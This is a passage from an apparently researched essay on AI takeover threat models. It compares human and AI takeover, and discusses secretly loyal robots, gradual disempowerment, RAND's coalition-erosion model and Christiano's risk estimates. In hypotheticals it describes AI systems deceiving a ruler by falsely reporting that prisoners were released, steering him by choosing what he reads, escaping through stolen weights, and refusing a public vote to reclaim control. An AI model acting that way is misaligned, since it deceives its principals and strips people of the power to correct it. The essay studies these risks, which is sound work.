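The effect can reverse the ranking. Suppose we could score everyone's values, and that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. AI scores average 60, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 30. Now suppose that only those who score below 40 would seize power. Although AI systems have better values on average, the ones that would seize power score about 22 on average, compared with about 35 for the humans who would.

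Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the problem, because being willing to seize power is not quite the same as having bad values. A person might want everyone to be happy and still be willing to break the law to achieve it. Similarly, developers might give an AI system good aims but fail to teach it to accept correction. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the system was uncooperative but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

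He also doubts that AI systems would care about things that seem senseless to humans, since they learn many of the same concepts as we do. One reader objected that systems in reinforcement learning, where training rewards successful actions, routinely pick up goals that their trainers did not intend. Another pointed out that a goal can be easy to understand and still be the wrong one. For example, an AI system that wanted as many factories as possible would have a comprehensible goal but could be a terrible ruler.

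Several readers thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. An AI that takes over may have mostly decent values if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and humans might not survive them. Davidson replied that he was asking how bad a takeover would be if it happened, not how likely it was. But as one reader pointed out, the difficulty of alignment affects both, because the faults that lead a system to seize power may also make it a worse ruler.

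#### What a takeover tells us about the human

Davidson suspects the sort of person who would seize the world is self-obsessed and ruthless. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks AI systems are less likely to be. An AI with strange goals might kill people because they were in the way, but it would have less reason to torture them. He thinks this is one of the main reasons human takeover could be especially bad.

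He also gives a reason for hope. People often use cruelty to get or keep power, so a ruler who was completely secure and had enough of everything might have less use for it.

One critic argued that a human ruler would at least be much less likely to cause human extinction, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether it is love, admiration or fear. Another reader was less reassured, noting that Hitler needed the cooperation of those around him and might have killed most of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he chose with an AI. The critic answered that even then there would be survivors, and with them some possibility of change.

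#### Mistakes

The fourth premise is that a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to do something catastrophically stupid, such as mishandling a threat or a dangerous new technology. Davidson considers this very important, but he concedes that a ruler who followed AI advice could do as well as an AI. Anyone who took over the world with the help of AI would have such advice, so the premise applies mainly to rulers too proud or suspicious to follow it.

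#### Weighing the argument

Davidson's argument shows that a human takeover is not automatically less bad than an AI takeover. But it doesn't establish his tentative conclusion, because the first two premises depend on how hard alignment will be, and evidence from the well-behaved chatbots of 2025 cannot settle that. One reader of the same arguments thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a human takeover would probably be better.

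Another reader pointed out that the comparison between average cases may not help anyone decide whether to work on alignment, because such work makes the most difference where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI system they had almost aligned might keep more human values than a typical system that takes over.

Some precautions help against takeover by people and by AI, whichever is worse. For example, one reader noted that better security around model weights makes it harder for a ruthless group to steal a powerful system and for the system itself to escape.

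### Which would be easier to reverse?

Davidson compares how bad the two kinds of takeover would be, which is separate from how long they would last. A mild AI government might last a million years, even though a cruel ruler might die next year. The table compares some ways power could return to the people.

| What might end the regime | Earlier dictator | Human ruler with obedient AI | AI rulers |
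|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse to fight | Possible | Only if humans still serve, or the AI can refuse | Only if the AI depends on human soldiers |
| Workers strike | Can bring the country to a halt | Little effect if AI can replace them | Little effect if AI can replace them |
| The ruler dies | Certain eventually | Likely, unless technology prevents it | Does not apply in the same way |
| The ruler relents | Possible | Possible, and the AI would carry out the order | Possible, if the AI's goals allow it |
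| Someone else takes command | Needs supporters | Might need only the right codes | There may be no human command to take |

Human rulers have weaknesses that AI rulers may lack. Readers of Davidson's note pointed out that a human has to sleep, has only one body, and usually wants other people's approval. Others replied that very advanced AI might give a human ruler near-perfect protection and perhaps a way to stop ageing, which would remove two of the most dependable limits on a tyrant.

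A ruler's death matters partly because his successor might restore free elections. Suppose that each ruler lasts 25 years and each successor has an independent 10% chance of restoring them. The chance that at least one successor has done so is about 34% after four successions, or a century, and about 57% after eight. The country would have none of these chances if the ruler never died, or if he left his AI to enforce his instructions after his death.

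A human ruler could also change his mind. He might grow bored or ashamed, or his daughter might persuade him. Because his AI obeys him, he could restore the courts and parliament with a single order. AI rulers might relent too, but people know far less about what would change their minds, and it might not be anything that would change a human's.

The same obedience gives other people a way to gain control that they would not have under AI rulers that answered to nobody. An AI system that takes orders must have some way of recognising who may give them. If an aide stole the ruler's codes, or a committee inherited them when the ruler died, control of the whole apparatus could change hands in a day. This might free the country or only replace one tyrant with another.

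On balance, a human takeover with obedient AI is probably easier to reverse than an AI takeover in which the systems have equally firm control. But citizens may be no more able to reverse it themselves. If the ruler's robots can defeat any revolt, citizens have very little ability to take power back and must wait for him to relent, die or lose the codes that control the robots.

AI rule could also be the easier of the two to reverse if people designed it to be reversible. One reader imagined an AI model serving as a "guardian" for a fixed term, after which humanity could replace it or end the arrangement. That would be reversible as long as people kept the means to remove a guardian that refused to step down.

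### Secret loyalty and the dependent ruler

Secretly loyal AI is hard to classify because whether it counts as aligned and under control depends on whose point of view is taken. Suppose an army's robots appear to obey the elected government but are loyal to the head of the company that made them. For the government, this is an alignment failure and a loss of control, though it does not know it yet. But the robots are aligned with the company head and under his control, so if they seize the country for him, it is a human takeover.

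Secrecy could make such a takeover more fragile or more permanent. If investigators expose the plot before the robots act, the government might still have time to disconnect them. But if only the company head knows how to command the robots, and he dies the day after the coup, they might go on defending his interests as they understood them. Nobody could then call them off, and the human takeover would have become a loss of control without any change in the robots' goals.

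The second mixed case is a ruler who reads only reports written by AI and always follows its advice. One reader of Davidson's note said the two kinds of takeover are not completely distinct, because any human who took over the world would observe, decide and act largely through AI.

One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if the ruler and the AI disagreed. Suppose he rejects its advice and orders the release of all political prisoners. If the AI opens the prisons, he holds power, even if he rarely uses it. If it falsely tells him the prisoners have been released, the AI holds power and he is a figurehead.

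This test fails if the AI can make sure the ruler never disagrees with it. It might choose his reading so carefully that releasing the prisoners never crosses his mind. It would then obey every order he gave and still decide what happened. We would have to ask whether he could reach a different conclusion given accurate information from someone else. A ruler who sometimes consulted independent advisers or visited a prison would be harder to steer.

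This kind of dependence is not always a sign of AI takeover. A ruler may follow every suggestion from an honest adviser because they serve his aims, just as a patient may do whatever a good doctor recommends. The dependence can be a sign of takeover when the adviser starts to serve aims of its own. Both the ruler and an outsider might find the two cases hard to tell apart.

### Classifying the coup and the lawful makers

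The coup is a human takeover because its AI systems obey the plotters throughout. It is misuse in the broad sense, but under Shah and colleagues' narrower definition it is misuse only if the plotters act against the developer's wishes.

The test case does not specify whether the coup is reversible. If it happens in one small country, foreign governments might be able to defeat the plotters even if its citizens cannot. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world, which might leave no outside power to help.

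The case of the lawful makers is an aligned-to-creators outcome without a coup. Their AI does what they want, and they gain lasting control without breaking any law. This would be misuse only if they meant to cause harm, and they might mean well. The outcome may also have a structural cause, if competition would have put another company in the same position had these makers held back.

This is a human takeover if the public did not knowingly let the makers gain power. If the makers hid what their AI could do until nobody could refuse them, it is a takeover even though they committed no crime.

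Power can be taken back from the makers while legislatures can still break up the company, courts can enforce that decision, and the country can either manage without the company's AI or force the company to keep it running. This becomes much harder once the makers can decide who sits in those legislatures and courts. They might reach that point without any single contract or acquisition marking it, and without any visible change in the law.

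## Permanent loss of control without a seizure of power

In the handover, voters and firms pass decisions to AI systems one at a time, and nobody has to want the result, whereas the lawful makers want the power they end up with. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that such a process could cause humanity to permanently lose its influence. It describes the loss as "effectively irreversible", even though the argument does not require any AI system to disobey anyone.

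### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A factory that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government that lets its citizens starve loses taxpayers and soldiers.

AI could remove that need. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. The same pressure applies to ministries, armies and newspapers. Managers may replace even staff they like in order to keep up with competitors.

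Firms would then have less reason to provide what people want. People who lose their wages spend less, so firms sell more to other firms and to whoever owns the machines. If households' share of all spending fell from 60% to 5%, for example, a firm could ignore their wishes and lose very few sales.

Culture could drift in a similar way. A belief that badly harmed its followers used to have trouble spreading because it needed living people to pass it on. AI systems could write about such a belief and repeat it to one another without people.

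The state would also need its citizens less once AI firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

People normally use one of these institutions to correct another, as when voters get a government to restrain an industry. But a government that depends on taxes from AI firms will hesitate to restrain them. The firms can also pay for the media that shape what voters think. So the three drifts reinforce one another, until people can no longer control resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, since people need land, energy and food that other parts of the economy would be using.

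Every AI system in this scenario could be aligned with the firm or ministry that uses it. The cause of the loss of control is structural, like the railway timetables of 1914, so making each system more obedient to its user would not remove it.

### Where the irreversibility comes from

Most of these steps explain how people would lose influence but don't show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and a permanent lack of realistic means to restore it. They add that formal authority could outlast real influence. For example, a parliament might still meet and pass laws that had no effect.

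On this argument, the loss would be permanent because people could push institutions back towards human interests only by withholding their labour, taxes or consent, and institutions would no longer need any of these. A general strike can stop a country where people do 80% of the essential work, but it might cause little more than delays where they do 5%.

Elections are harder to fit into this argument, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. If the AI systems in the ministries follow the law, they will hand their work back when a new government orders them to. The argument therefore needs a reason why a majority that wanted to reverse course could not vote to do so.

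In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get their power back. AI systems in control would have to decide to return it, and might not. People might no longer have the skills to do without AI. Removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

Only the first of these could make reversal impossible on its own. People can relearn skills, perhaps with AI as their teacher, and they can pay high costs over many years. But a slow reversal is at risk of being abandoned when governments change. For example, if people in a country do 10% of the essential work, can relearn another five percentage points a year, and need to reach 60% before they can run things safely, reversal would take ten years. With elections every four years, the policy would have to survive two of them, and if it had a 70%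 chance each time, it would have a 49% chance of lasting. If voters had started when people still did 40% of the work, reversal would have taken four years and could have finished before the next election.

Other countries may also carry on automating. If their economies grew by 10% a year and the reversing country's by 2%, an automating economy that started at the same size would be about 4.5 times as large after 20 years. Voters might accept being poorer but not being unable to defend themselves. A majority in one country might then be able to reverse automation only if majorities in rival countries chose to do the same.

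So a majority's attempt at reversal would fail if the systems running the state refused its orders, or if the country could not get through the transition safely. The argument includes no threshold for how much automation would create either condition. It is a good reason to expect reversal to be slow, expensive and easy to abandon, which is roughly what "effectively irreversible" suggests, but a much weaker reason to think reversal would be impossible.

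### RAND's model of eroding agency

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a more precise way to find the point where people lose the ability to reverse course. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

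In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions if AI systems replace the human councillors one at a time.

| Council | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
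| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 human, 4 AIs | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AIs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement changes only one seat, but the third matters most. Three remaining humans can vote the AI systems off the council if they agree, but two would also need an AI councillor's vote. The council might make the same decisions as before for years, so people might not notice that humans had lost the power to reverse the replacements.

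Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, because AI systems become members of the group that decides. They also describe human disenfranchisement, in which automation leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. This is narrower than Bales's term. For instance, if the council dropped two of its five human members without replacing them, two of the remaining three could decide everything.

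The third mechanism is agenda control, where AI systems have no vote but choose the options that people vote on. If an AI system cuts twenty possible hospital sites to three, five human councillors still make the final choice, and the council stays in the top row of the table. But the best site may have been among the other seventeen. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options they never see. A second list from someone independent would help, as long as that person did not use the same AI.

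In the model, erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit this description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition. Whether the arrangement is permanent depends on whether the members would ever give up power and whether anyone outside the coalition could make them. The mathematics does not settle who the members are or whether their control is permanent.

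Boudreaux suggests looking for warning signs by tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate is ambiguous, since people also override advice less often when it gets better. One way to tell the difference would be to insert a few plainly wrong recommendations and count how many of them people accept. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions. They want organisations to assess their ability to restore human decision-making, which would require keeping some people with the necessary skills.

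### Decisive and accumulative risk

Gradual harm could also end with society breaking down instead of running smoothly without human influence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

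Many of the smaller harms are familiar social problems, such as AI-generated disinformation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Suppose people stop trusting official announcements because fake ones are everywhere, and shops stop taking cash because AI handles payments so well. A week-long payment failure that the country could once have survived might now lead to panic and looting, mostly because of these earlier changes.

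Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out catastrophes that accumulate gradually. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses both end in something unrecoverable, but they differ in how it comes about. The seizure of power fits the decisive hypothesis. The handover is gradual, but it does not fit her accumulative hypothesis well, because that hypothesis ends in collapse, and in the handover society keeps running.

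After a collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes, the AI systems might have stopped working too. In that case, humans would have lost control over their future without anyone else gaining it, so this would not be an AI takeover even under Carlsmith's broad definition. Whether the loss would be permanent is a separate question. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its population. A modern society that had forgotten how to farm without machines might find recovery harder, but it could relearn from the written instructions in its libraries.

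### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that in both accounts feedback only makes the danger worse. But people notice what is happening to them and organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to resist.

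Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Such an upheaval would not necessarily restore human influence. He imagines one political bloc of people whose living depends on AI and another of people it has displaced. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

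Early resistance is consistent with the argument about leverage. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after striking in 2023, when the studios still needed writers. The same strike might achieve nothing once studios no longer needed them. The history of protest is therefore good evidence that people would object, but reversibility depends on whether enough of them would object while they could still stop the process.

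Jedlička's point about differences between countries seems more damaging to the claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and are likely to adopt it at different speeds. Some might keep people in important roles for decades longer than others, and those people would still know how to run a society without AI. Competition could reduce these differences, but Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that this applies to countries as well as firms.

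#### Warnings from aligned AI

A critic in an online discussion of the paper argued that AI systems will probably be aligned well enough not to lie to their owners or tamper with measurements. Company owners and politicians would then know what their systems were doing and could change course if the results were obviously bad. The critic was not very confident, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing humans would secretly scheme against them at perhaps 20%. Another reader suggested that AI could forecast the consequences of a request before carrying it out, so only very foolish people would ask for something disastrous.

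One of the paper's co-authors replied, noting that the others might not agree with everything in the reply. The co-author argued that much of the harm businesses do comes from ruthless pursuit of profit and involves no outright lies. A chief executive may also see that her company is doing damage but be unable to stop it because her competitors do the same thing, and closing one department would not end the practice elsewhere.

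This is a good answer to the claim that honest AI would be enough. Governments have struggled to act together on climate change despite decades of clear scientific warnings. But the reply is incomplete without a reason to think AI would leave people as bad at cooperating as they are now. Honest AI systems might help rival companies or governments reach agreements, including agreements to preserve human influence, and check that everyone kept them.

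#### Owners who stay in control

The same critic thought the process would more likely concentrate power in a few people's hands than take it from everyone. In the critic's view, people would still own the capital and could redirect the AI systems working for them. The co-author replied that owners already have little idea what their shares are doing, and that AI systems would increasingly decide where capital goes.

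The critic accepted the first point but didn't think it mattered much, since companies mostly work for their shareholders. If AI made companies vastly richer, shareholders would presumably be richer too and could spend the money as they liked. The critic asked how shareholders would lose that purchasing power. They seem likely to keep it as long as they can sell their shares, dismiss their managers and rely on courts to enforce both rights. They could lose these powers if AI systems also ran the markets and courts, but not merely by failing to understand their investments.

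If human owners keep control, power is concentrated among them, as in the case of the lawful makers, and humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

#### Missing steps

Critics also say the story skips steps. The critic who asked about shareholders wanted a simple scenario, with each step plausible, in which AI systems end up spreading through space in pursuit of values no human endorsed while the remaining people slowly starve. Existing accounts explain why people might lose some influence but are less clear about how nearly everyone, including the rich, would lose nearly all of it.

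Measurement might help settle this. In another discussion, one commenter said that people had already lost control to large organisations and probably could not regain it unless civilisation collapsed. A sceptic replied that global wealth was rising and that companies had become much better at achieving their aims, and asked for a measure showing that human control had declined. The commenter had thought about this over the last few decades without finding a satisfying one. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions could provide such a measure for particular councils or companies, but being able to measure human influence would not show that it will fall.

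The co-author conceded that the paper says too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to AI takeover, and was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely. People who have already put AI systems in charge of armies and power grids have less to defend themselves with if those systems turn against them. On this view, even a handover that society could still reverse is dangerous, because AI systems could seize power before anyone reverses it.

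### Christiano's estimates

In 2023 Christiano published estimates of a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly "mess up" its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The second estimate includes irreversible damage other than takeover. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the breakdown of the 46% figure.

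| Outcome | Probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Of the 46 points, 24 involve no takeover. For the last 15 points, Christiano's examples include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Some of this could happen through gradual disempowerment, but a dystopia could also follow a coup, so the 15 points are not an estimate of the handover's probability.

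Christiano also includes all 22 percentage points of takeover risk in the irreversible total. This assigns no probability to a takeover that humans later reverse, or to one that does little lasting damage to their future. He may have thought such cases too unlikely to affect a rough figure. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he gave different numbers on different days.

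Another researcher responded by estimating a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of existential catastrophe overall, which makes takeover about three-quarters of the risk instead of about half. He was more sceptical of disasters without a takeover because he thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail. The disagreement is partly about whether people would let their institutions drift as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

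### Classifying the handover

The test case does not settle whether the handover is irrecoverable. By the end, nobody can run society without AI, so people could not switch the systems off tomorrow. They might still elect a government that spent ten years training doctors, engineers and tax officials to replace them. If the AI systems obeyed that government and other countries left it alone, people could recover control within a generation.

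Whether this kind of loss of control is an AI takeover depends on the definition and on who holds power at the end. It is not a takeover on Bales's definition, because nobody seizes power. It could be one on Carlsmith's if AI systems end up with most of the power. If their owners do, it is closer to the case of the lawful makers, and if many systems pursue conflicting goals, perhaps nobody has taken over. Chin and colleagues note that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Bales present their scenarios as "AI loss of control", though both describe people losing control in Chin and colleagues' broad sense.

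The classification could also change late in the process. Suppose that after forty years the citizens vote to take back their decisions, and the AI systems refuse. That refusal would be a seizure of power, so the handover would then also be a takeover under Bales's definition. But if the systems would have refused at any time in the previous twenty years, the handover had already been irreversible for twenty years before the seizure.
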